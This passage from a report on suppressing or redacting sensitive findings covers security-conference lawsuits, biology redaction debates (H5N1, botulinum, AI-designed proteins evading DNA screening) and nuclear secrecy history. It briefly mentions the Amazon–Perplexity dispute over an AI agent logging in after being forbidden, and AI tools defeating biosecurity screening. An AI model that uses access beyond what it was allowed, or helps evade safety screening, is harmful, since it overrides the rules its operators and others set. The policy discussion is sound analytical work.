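Many security researchers believe that suppressing a talk always backfires. In *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, a second post on the Lynn affair, Schneier (2005) argued that the two companies had made the flaw the conference's biggest story, and that some hackers would now build an exploit just to get back at them. Kaminsky said of the Boston case that suppression "just highlights the speech you're trying to suppress".

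Everyone who follows the news learns from a lawsuit that a finding is real and that its target is worried. But this attention spreads the details only if somebody has them. Cisco and the Boston agency acted after the conferences had printed or copied the slides. Juniper and Volkswagen acted weeks earlier, before any audience had the material, and the details stayed private although both disputes made the news.

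The well-known cases are also a biased sample. If a researcher receives a lawyer's letter in May and quietly withdraws, the talk never appears in the programme, so journalists don't notice that it is missing. EFF's lawyers hear from researchers throughout the year, and more often before the Las Vegas conferences, but only a few of these disputes become public.

Some speakers withhold findings before anyone has threatened them. A month after Sklyarov's arrest, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken a system for protecting digital video but would not publish the details, because he feared legal trouble when he visited the United States. His silence achieved little, since another team published similar weaknesses that November. Nobody knows how many others have withheld findings without saying so.

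"Always" is wrong, and even "usually" is hard to support without knowing about the cases that never became public. The claim that a threat made just before a talk usually comes too late is better supported.

### What the law now protects

American researchers now have more legal protection than Sklyarov did, though most of it concerns two statutes. The DMCA bans both breaking a digital lock and supplying tools to do so. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the first ban, and since 2016 one of these has covered good-faith security research on many devices. The exemption does not cover supplying tools, which is what prosecutors accused Sklyarov of. It also has to be renewed, and petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for researchers.

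In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a similar exemption for research on generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control over access to their systems, such as the power to suspend accounts, rather than the DMCA.

The CFAA has changed little, but prosecutors use it differently. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told them not to charge people for good-faith security research. At BSides Las Vegas in August 2026, Leonard Bailey, a former prosecutor at the department, described the long effort behind such reforms. Whittaker reports that Bailey gave researchers much of the credit because they had sought out prosecutors, and that he thought Congress was unlikely to amend the law soon. Because the protection is only a policy, a later administration could withdraw it. The policy also does not stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting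 under their own laws.

Many companies now also publish a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. If the pump manufacturer had one, Ines could test its pumps with much less fear of a lawsuit. But the promise would not bind the hospital whose network she used, and the rules might forbid her from publishing without the manufacturer's consent.

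Safe harbours work partly by giving researchers permission, because the CFAA punishes access without authorisation. A pending appeal between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns whether an AI agent breaks the law by logging in with a customer's password after Amazon has forbidden it to. *Policy Pulse* warns that the ruling could affect the protection AI-assisted research now has.

Britain offers researchers less protection. A cybersecurity bill was moving through Parliament in July 2026, but it did not include the defence that researchers want under the Computer Misuse Act. A defence was being discussed separately, but the proposal was narrow and, according to researchers campaigning for reform, would exclude people who build working demonstrations of an attack, as Ines did.

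None of these reforms would have resolved the Lynn or immobiliser cases, which were largely about trade secrets, copyright and confidentiality. They would also do little for speakers whose own employers object. Employers stopped Jack and the Tor researchers without going to court, and Lynn had to resign to give his talk.

### What the conferences do

Conferences are more willing to resist vendors than speakers' employers. Before Lynn's talk, Moss tried to accommodate Cisco and ISS's request to remove Lynn's material, but Black Hat refused to let the companies present their own version in his place. Moss later said the conference would not change how it selected speakers, and asked whether he was supposed to station people beside the stage "with a hook". In 2014, though, Black Hat dropped the Tor talk when the university withheld its approval, and it could hardly have made the researchers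 speak.

Other speakers sometimes step in when a talk is stopped. At DEF CON in 2008, the Dutch journalist Brenno de Winter gave his own talk about transit cards in the Boston students' slot. In 2015, a talk on ProxyHam, a device for hiding an internet user's location, disappeared from DEF CON's programme without an official explanation. Two other researchers then scheduled a session on how the device worked, according to Linux Today's *DEF CON ProxyHam Talk Disappears but Technology is No Secret*.

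In August 2024 the lock company Digilock sent a legal threat to Dennis Giese, a researcher who had shared his findings with the company months earlier. The letter arrived on a Thursday afternoon, and Giese was due to speak at DEF CON the next morning. EFF lawyers at the conference met Digilock's lawyers and arranged a conversation between Giese and Digilock's chief executive. The company withdrew the threat and told Giese how it planned to fix the flaws. He added that information to his talk and gave it on Sunday.

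No talk withdrawn since then seems to have caused a dispute as public as the one in Boston. Threats may have become rarer, or speakers may be giving in earlier. EFF (2026) again offered legal help to speakers at the Las Vegas conferences that August. Its lawyers usually get at least a couple of weeks to prepare, so Ines should contact them before her talk appears in the programme.

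## Biology: publishing the result without the recipe

Redaction removes only the dangerous details, whereas a court order or an employer's veto stops a whole talk. In biology, these details are usually a method or a genetic sequence. Under *tiered access*, the authors also give the missing details to people who apply and pass a check. Somebody has to decide which details are dangerous and who may see them.

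### Asilomar, 1975

In their best-known attempt to govern themselves, biologists restricted experiments but did not withhold any results. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could assess the hazards. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume.

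The organisers admitted more than a dozen reporters on condition that they stayed for the whole meeting and filed nothing until it ended, an embargo of a few days. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered the conference as "both exciting and confusing" because people could discuss some basic questions only "in great disorder". A reporter who left on the first evening would have described that disorder without knowing the outcome.

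By the end, the scientists agreed almost unanimously that most of the experiments could go ahead with suitable containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, then issued guidelines that lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards (NIH, 2026).

Asilomar is widely seen as the first time science regulated itself, according to an account republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. But the participants were worried about accidents, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Publishing a method can help prevent accidents, because other laboratories learn how to do the work safely, but it does not protect against a reader who wants to start an outbreak.

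### Bird flu, 2011–2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports that laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had American funding to find out whether it could.

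On 12 September 2011 Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, an eyewitness account in Scientific American, says that hundreds of people heard him call this "very bad news" and joke that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". He declined to give the exact mutations. Fouchier and colleagues later said they had chosen not to present the data in full, and had consulted their American funder and the conference organisers about making the results public.

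#### The request to redact

At about the same time, Fouchier submitted a full manuscript to the journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted a similar study to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee of experts, to review both.

On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and specific mutations, and it put the request in writing the next day, according to the editor's statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The board wanted both papers to report their main conclusion and explain the safety measures, but its request was not binding.

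The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. In them, board members wrote that their recommendation was unanimous and that nobody had made one like it in the life sciences before. The government also announced that it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. Both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government built such a system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

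In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. It eventually lasted about a year.

#### The closed meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed two-day meeting in February. The 22 experts included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of their American funder and the board's chair, Paul Keim. Editors from both journals also took part. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the experts unanimously thought a redaction process could not be set up quickly. The group preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay, to leave time to explain the research to the public and review its safety. Keim and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, did not support full publication.

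Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told CIDRAP that the choice of participants seemed to make the group more likely to oppose restrictions. Many were scientists, and the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share flu viruses. Outsiders also couldn't examine some of the evidence. Kawaoka told *Nature* that data on the virus in the wild had clarified the threat, but cited confidentiality when asked for details.

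#### The board changes its mind

On 29 and 30 March the board met in closed session to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

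The majority now thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so a reader could not quickly use either one to cause harm. New field data also suggested that knowing about particular mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Finally, the majority feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to keep useful health information from them.

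The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised manuscript would still help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted it would immediately help health agencies, whose surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to officials that the meeting's agenda had put finding a way out of the dispute ahead of weighing the risks properly. The letter soon reached journalists.

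Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send the revised manuscript to *Science*. The government granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

### Why the redaction never took effect

Hundreds of people had heard about Fouchier's result before the board saw either manuscript. The talk had revealed that such a virus was possible and roughly how the laboratory had approached the problem, but not the recipe. It had also made the virus seem deadlier than it did to most of the board when they later read the revised paper. On 29 February Fouchier tried to correct what he called misperceptions by showing some of the data at a public meeting in Washington. Doubters could not check his account properly because the board wanted to withhold the details they needed.

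People with the full manuscripts also included editors, peer reviewers, officials and more than twenty board members. No leak from this group is publicly known, but the method would have remained on their computers even if it had been deleted from the printed paper.

The biggest obstacle was that no system existed for controlling access to the details. Fouchier and colleagues listed 16 countries and territories where H5N1 had infected people or animals, and argued that the health services of all of them needed the details, as did international reference laboratories, companies developing vaccines, drugs and tests, and other laboratories studying the virus. The list included Iran, and American officials were very unlikely to approve every country on it. Nobody had settled who would choose the recipients, what they would have to sign or which country's law would apply if one of them disclosed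 the details.

Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from health agencies as well as attackers. It would also have been awkward for the WHO, which had spent years persuading countries to share virus samples in return for some of the benefits. Both laboratories had received samples through the WHO's network.

The scientists had finished the experiments, written them up and described one of them in public before anyone asked what should stay secret. The board concluded that funders and laboratories should spot such problems early in a project.

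### For openness and for restraint

The scientists argued for openness mainly because some people need the details. A health agency that knows which mutations matter can act faster when it finds one in poultry. Vaccine developers can test their products against the most relevant strains. Fouchier and colleagues also warned that laboratories might accidentally create a dangerous variant if they did not know what to avoid, and had used published papers to identify some laboratories at risk of doing so. They called nature "the prime bioterrorist", since viruses from animals have killed many millions of people without human help.

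They added that they had used only published methods, so other virologists could do similar experiments anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case. Health agencies hardly needed the paper if experts could easily work out the details, and otherwise the paper would save an attacker a good deal of work. Probably a few well-equipped laboratories could have repeated the research without the paper, but most health agencies and most terrorists could not, so publication would help both the agencies and the terrorists.

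The biosecurity case for restraint starts with the possible harm. In January 2012 the board's members thought an airborne strain might do more harm than the 1918 flu pandemic, and argued that the world could prepare for one knowing only that it was possible. A government does not need a list of mutations to stockpile vaccine. Withholding a method is also easier to reverse than publishing it, because authors can release it later but cannot withdraw it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

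Fouchier and colleagues considered agreement between the two camps "virtually impossible". In their view, infectious disease specialists may accept a small extra risk for a large health benefit, while biosecurity experts accept almost none. But by March the board was less divided than this suggests. Even the majority wanted to withhold any information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and all members saw a "critical need" for a secure way to share such findings. The board was therefore judging two particular papers, and would probably have resisted full publication of a more dangerous result.

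### A withheld sequence and a closed meeting

The next well-known redaction did take effect. In October 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which causes botulism. They knew of no antitoxin that worked against it, so they published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to release once a treatment existed.

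The researchers decided to withhold the sequence before publication, when few people had it, and they had not already announced the result at a conference. However, outside laboratories could not check the claim until they obtained the bacteria. In 2015 government scientists reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin after all. Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution, but it delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed.

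In May 2016 about 150 scientists, lawyers and business people met by invitation at Harvard to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The organisers asked them not to talk to journalists or post about the meeting. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, declined to attend. He and Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist, argued publicly that a project with such large moral consequences should not start in private.

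George Church, one of the organisers, said that they had planned an open meeting, but a journal was reviewing their paper about the project and did not want them to discuss it publicly before publication. The meeting was therefore closed to comply with the journal's embargo, not to protect the public. The paper appeared three weeks later, but by then many people had heard of the project as a secret plan to make human beings. The California scientists had told everyone what they were withholding and why, and their redaction drew much less suspicion.

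### Details on application

Microsoft's researchers faced the same problem as Fouchier and handled it more like a software vulnerability. Many laboratories order DNA from manufacturers, which often use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, showed that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software did not reliably detect them.

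The team had found the weakness about two years earlier, while preparing an example for a workshop. It sent its test sequences to four developers of screening software, whose programs missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers patched them, the programs each missed only a few per cent, according to ChEnected's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The team published after the patches, as it would have under an ordinary embargo.

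The researchers still had data that could help someone evade the software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Other researchers who want it must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and biosecurity experts review the request. The data and code are in several tiers, ranked by how dangerous they are. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. There are also plans for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another trusted body to take over if IBBIS closes.

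This arrangement answers most of the questions the board could not answer in 2012. An independent body chooses the recipients, they know the terms, and the secrecy can end. But IBBIS has an easier job than the US government had with H5N1, because the people who need the data are mostly researchers and screening companies, and no country's outbreak response depends on getting it immediately. Checking staff from 16 governments during an epidemic would be much harder, and some of them might object to a private organisation deciding what they could read.

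Controlled access also protects only the finished data. The design tools are free, so a skilled person could try to produce similar sequences without applying for access. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, therefore wants safeguards built into the tools, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing access to such tools on the level of risk.

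Endy, the critic of the Harvard meeting, worried instead that so much attention to software flaws could distract people from secret state weapons programmes, which would not need to order DNA from a company that screens. Ordinary customers can also avoid screening. According to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), most screening was still voluntary in June 2026, and standards varied between companies.

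### Mirror life: warning before there is a recipe

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life normally uses only one form of each. A *mirror organism* would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and called on researchers not to create them. One of them, Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

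The group was probably right to publish the warning openly, although it drew attention to a possible weapon. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so there was no finished recipe to steal. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years. The warning also had to reach every laboratory and funder that might take a step towards one, and a confidential briefing for a few dozen specialists would have missed most of them.

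Scientists have since debated the subject at international meetings, including ones in Paris and Manchester in 2025. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who helped write the warning, says that almost everyone considers creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines, so scientists have to decide how far research on them can go before it brings someone too close to making a living mirror cell. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

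If the research gets close, openness will become harder to defend. A paper that removed one of the last obstacles would raise the same questions as Fouchier's, but people would have had years to prepare for them.

### The current American rules

The United States now mainly tries to prevent the most dangerous experiments, so that there is no result to redact. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. The new policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that could seriously harm society and that either seeks to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways or has a substantial risk of doing so. Making an agent more transmissible is one of the seven, so the ban would probably cover both of the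 2011 bird flu studies. It also covers the creation of mirror organisms.

A new independent body must review research that might fall into the banned category before an agency can fund it. Federal money also cannot go to life sciences research in countries on a government list of concern. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a listed country, institution or person, so Microsoft's study would probably have been allowed even with federal money.

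The rules on publication are much lighter. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure for risky papers, and if a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any conditions their funder placed on sharing information. A project's safety plan may include alerting a journal before submission. Officials may also count an information hazard among a project's harms, which could let them refuse funding because of what readers might learn. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication. The policy still does not create the secure channel the board called for in 2012.

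Scientists' reactions were mixed. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported further criticism in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

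Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy gives them 120 days to issue it in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects the agency has already flagged will stay paused until the agency's own requirements are in place. According to 虎嗅网, officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

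## Nuclear research: from voluntary silence to secrecy by law

The current American policy on biology is meant to stop dangerous experiments before they produce a result. Nuclear physicists could not do this in 1939, because teams in Paris and New York were already working on the crucial experiment when a colleague proposed secrecy.

### Szilard's request, 1939

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium atom splits after a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, those might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Europe for New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) says that leading British physicists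 thought his reaction would not work and found the idea of secrecy alien.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also rejected Szilard's proposal to keep fission research secret, replying "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, which to Fermi meant playing down a danger he thought unlikely. Szilard thought the danger was real and wanted to prepare for it.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking that nobody publish if fission released neutrons. But in the letter he suggested only that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and said that a cable would follow if those in New York agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French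 team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*, but Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay publication. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to record who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

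This was an embargo without an end date, and it protected the authors' credit. Two prominent British physicists supported it, a rival team in Washington promised to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, agreed despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie replied that he preferred "to publish now".

His team had several reasons. They disliked secrecy, feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the pact, and doubted that private copies could be kept from German and Soviet scientists. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They also believed the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington team had beaten them to the discovery. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, instead attributes the decision to a letter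 in the *Physical Review* that its authors had sent before they knew of the plan.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thinks Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because although the French refusal was decisive at the time, fission was discovered in Germany, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves.

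### Why it worked in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He saw that this was a sacrifice for someone at the start of a career, and proposed paying young physicists extra to withhold their work.

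That spring Fermi and the student, Herbert Anderson, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but agreed after a senior colleague asked him too. German physicists later got the measurement wrong and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart suggests that publication might have changed the course of the war, though historians disagree about how much the mistake held Germany back.

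In June two physicists at Berkeley published a result that other scientists recognised as a step towards a bomb. The two had not seen the connection. Voluntary silence cannot prevent this kind of mistake, because authors withhold only what they know to be sensitive.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, moved the decision to publish from authors to journals. He persuaded editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about June, but by that summer the committee controlled what American journals published on fission.

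Szilard had asked laboratories in several countries to trust each other in peacetime, whereas Breit needed the cooperation of only a few American editors, and by then the fall of France had made the danger obvious. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

Outsiders noticed the silence, however. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

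Weart emphasises that the physicists ran this system without the government. But according to the Nuclear Museum, the new National Defense Research Committee also blocked uranium papers in June 1940, and its head, Vannevar Bush, barred foreign-born scientists, including Szilard and Fermi, from the government's uranium committee.

### Born secret

After the war Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. A 1954 law kept nearly the same definition. Information leaves the category only when the government decides to release it.

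People call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, while other American information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government's position is that if someone working alone at home came up with a new principle of weapon design, their notes would be secret before any official had heard of them.

To see Restricted Data legally, a person normally needs a *clearance*, which the government grants after a background check, and a *need to know*, meaning that their work requires that particular information. After the war, the government applied the need-to-know rule even to the scientists who decided what to release. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, they received only the guidelines for their own field, because the full set would have given an overall picture of the bomb project.

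The penalties are also much heavier than those for breaking a voluntary rule such as the Chatham House Rule, where a listener risks not being invited back. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they intend the harm.

Even this law has gaps. Energy Department officials told Congress that possessing Restricted Data is not in itself a crime, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The government also cannot require private researchers to submit their work for review if they have never had access to such data.

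Security clearances do not guarantee loyalty or care. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the wartime bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1953 the American physicist John Wheeler lost a classified document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, as Wellerstein (2019) recounts in *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*.

Secrecy can also protect the people who impose it. Quist cites a 1995 government inquiry that found that officials in the late 1940s had kept documents about human radiation experiments classified because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment.

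The scientists who designed the system expected some secrets to be short-lived. In 1945, one test they used to decide what could go in the official history of the bomb was whether fifteen competent scientists with a good college laboratory could discover the information within a year. If they could, the information could pass that part of the review even if it was relevant to making bombs. In August 1946, a group of senior reviewers went further and advised that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

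### Geneva, 1955

The 1954 law made it easier to release information for civilian use, and the government began declassifying most civilian reactor technology in April 1955. That August, the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* reports 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments.

The American delegation handed over eight volumes of reactor blueprints and other data, according to *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper report from the conference. The N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets* reports that Soviet delegates surprised everyone two days later by presenting detailed fission measurements that both sides had kept secret. TIME's *The Atomic Future* quotes Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that "everybody feels he can talk freely".

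Governments had decided beforehand what to release, so the scientists could talk freely about cleared subjects without weighing every sentence. By contrast, the Pentagon officials who stopped papers at the 1982 optics conference left that decision until the day it opened.

Openness also served the intelligence agencies. Within a week of the conference, the Atomic Energy Commission (1955) wrote to the head of the CIA that it had collected "a large amount of information" from attendees, including reports of their conversations with foreigners. It asked for help analysing the material.

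### When the other side says it first

The first Geneva conference left out nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov lectured in Britain on attempts to generate electricity from fusion, research that the Americans still kept "rigidly secret", as TIME's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion* put it. American researchers discussed their own programme that June at a secret conference of 350 people (TIME's *Magnetic Bottle*, 1956). The United States and Britain announced in 1957 that they would declassify the field, and the second Geneva conference included it in 1958.

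In 1976, Leonid Rudakov of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute toured American fusion laboratories and told his hosts how Soviet researchers used electron beams to compress fusion fuel. His group had also reported producing fusion neutrons that year, according to Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron-beam fusion* (1977). A press article in the CIA's files, *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, cites his revelations as a sign of Soviet progress towards a new weapon.

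American officials reportedly treated part of what Rudakov had said as secret, although he had said it openly to American scientists. One argument for doing so is that an American weapons scientist who repeated Rudakov's lecture might have shown other countries that the idea was sound. A federal appeals court had used similar reasoning in 1975, when it ruled that leaked information does not become public just because somebody has printed it, since confirmation from an official in a position to know makes it more credible.

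The argument is much weaker if the aim was to keep anything from the Soviet Union, which already knew what its own scientist had said. American researchers without clearances were most affected, because they could not discuss the lecture properly with colleagues who had them.

### Pugwash

The private Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *British Pugwash Group*, 22 scientists attended the first one, including seven Americans and three from the Soviet Union. Participants speak for themselves, not for their governments. Journalists are not admitted, and Scientific Russia says that at the end participants tell them only which issues were discussed.

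Under the rules, participants may not reveal who said what, but they are meant to pass on the ideas. British Pugwash (2025) describes the meetings as a channel to "the highest levels of government". A Soviet physicist could therefore suggest a compromise on weapons inspections, which required no secret weapons data, and an American could take it to Washington without exposing the physicist at home.

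Pugwash's confidentiality rule has no end date, which makes the movement's results hard to judge. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, explains that nobody may disclose who said or did what without that person's consent, and that Pugwash had no procedure for lifting this rule. He had taken part for decades but still called his conclusions about its achievements tentative. A rule that expired after, say, thirty years would have protected most careers and given historians evidence to check.

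### The *Progressive* case, 1979

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb shut the public out of a debate but did not stop other countries from getting the bomb. It asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to investigate. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons factories and museums, and interviewing people, including Energy Department officials. Then he wrote an article describing how he thought the bomb worked.

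The magazine sent drafts to several reviewers. One, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish the article, then passed the draft to the government. The editors later submitted the article themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy.

The government sued in March 1979. It admitted that some of the information was public, but argued that Morland had combined it into something new and dangerous. The judge agreed and barred publication, saying the article contained ideas that he could not find in public sources and that were "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb".

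By suing, the government confirmed much of what it wanted to hide. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, said in a public sworn statement that the article was broadly correct about the basic principles. The House committee called the release of his statement and another expert's "a serious breach of security", because officials normally refuse to say whether such articles are right. That September a newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, covering similar ground. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article about half a year late.

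So the general idea did not stay secret from a determined amateur, though Morland had questioned officials as well as using public sources. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had come closer to testing what public sources alone could reveal in 1945, when they set out to explain the atomic bomb using the official history and other published work. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* says that the War Department objected.

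Knowing the idea behind the bomb was far from enough to build one. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) found that Morland's draft contained serious errors and none of the measurements a builder would need. They thought a country starting from it would have to spend billions of dollars. All four were physicists who had reviewed the draft for the magazine and later helped its defence, so they were not neutral, but their point about cost is hard to dispute. One of them, George Stanford, still worried that publication might remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt a country to start work it would otherwise not have begun.

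### Nuclear conferences now

Specialists now keep most sensitive details out of conference talks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not use its nuclear security conferences in Vienna to exchange secrets about particular sites. A speaker there can, for example, explain how to test a power station's alarms without saying which alarms failed. In its 2015 guidance on information security, the agency tells states to decide which details could help a thief or saboteur, such as guards' response plans and shipment routes, and to share those only with people who need them.

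When a government wants advice on a real weakness, it can invite a small IAEA team to inspect its sites. The team's report is confidential, and the government decides whether to publish any of it.

The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional society for people who guard, measure and keep track of nuclear material, publishes papers from its annual meeting. Much of the checking for sensitive content happens at the speakers' workplaces. Staff at American weapons laboratories, for example, need their employer's approval before they present. A paper from Los Alamos carries a number beginning "LA-UR", for "unlimited release", so the audience knows someone has reviewed it.

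This system is a form of redaction, and as with Breit's committee, authors do not make the decision alone. The system works best for employees of institutions with trained reviewers. An independent researcher who discovers a weakness in a power station's locks has no such reviewers to consult.

### Secrets or uranium

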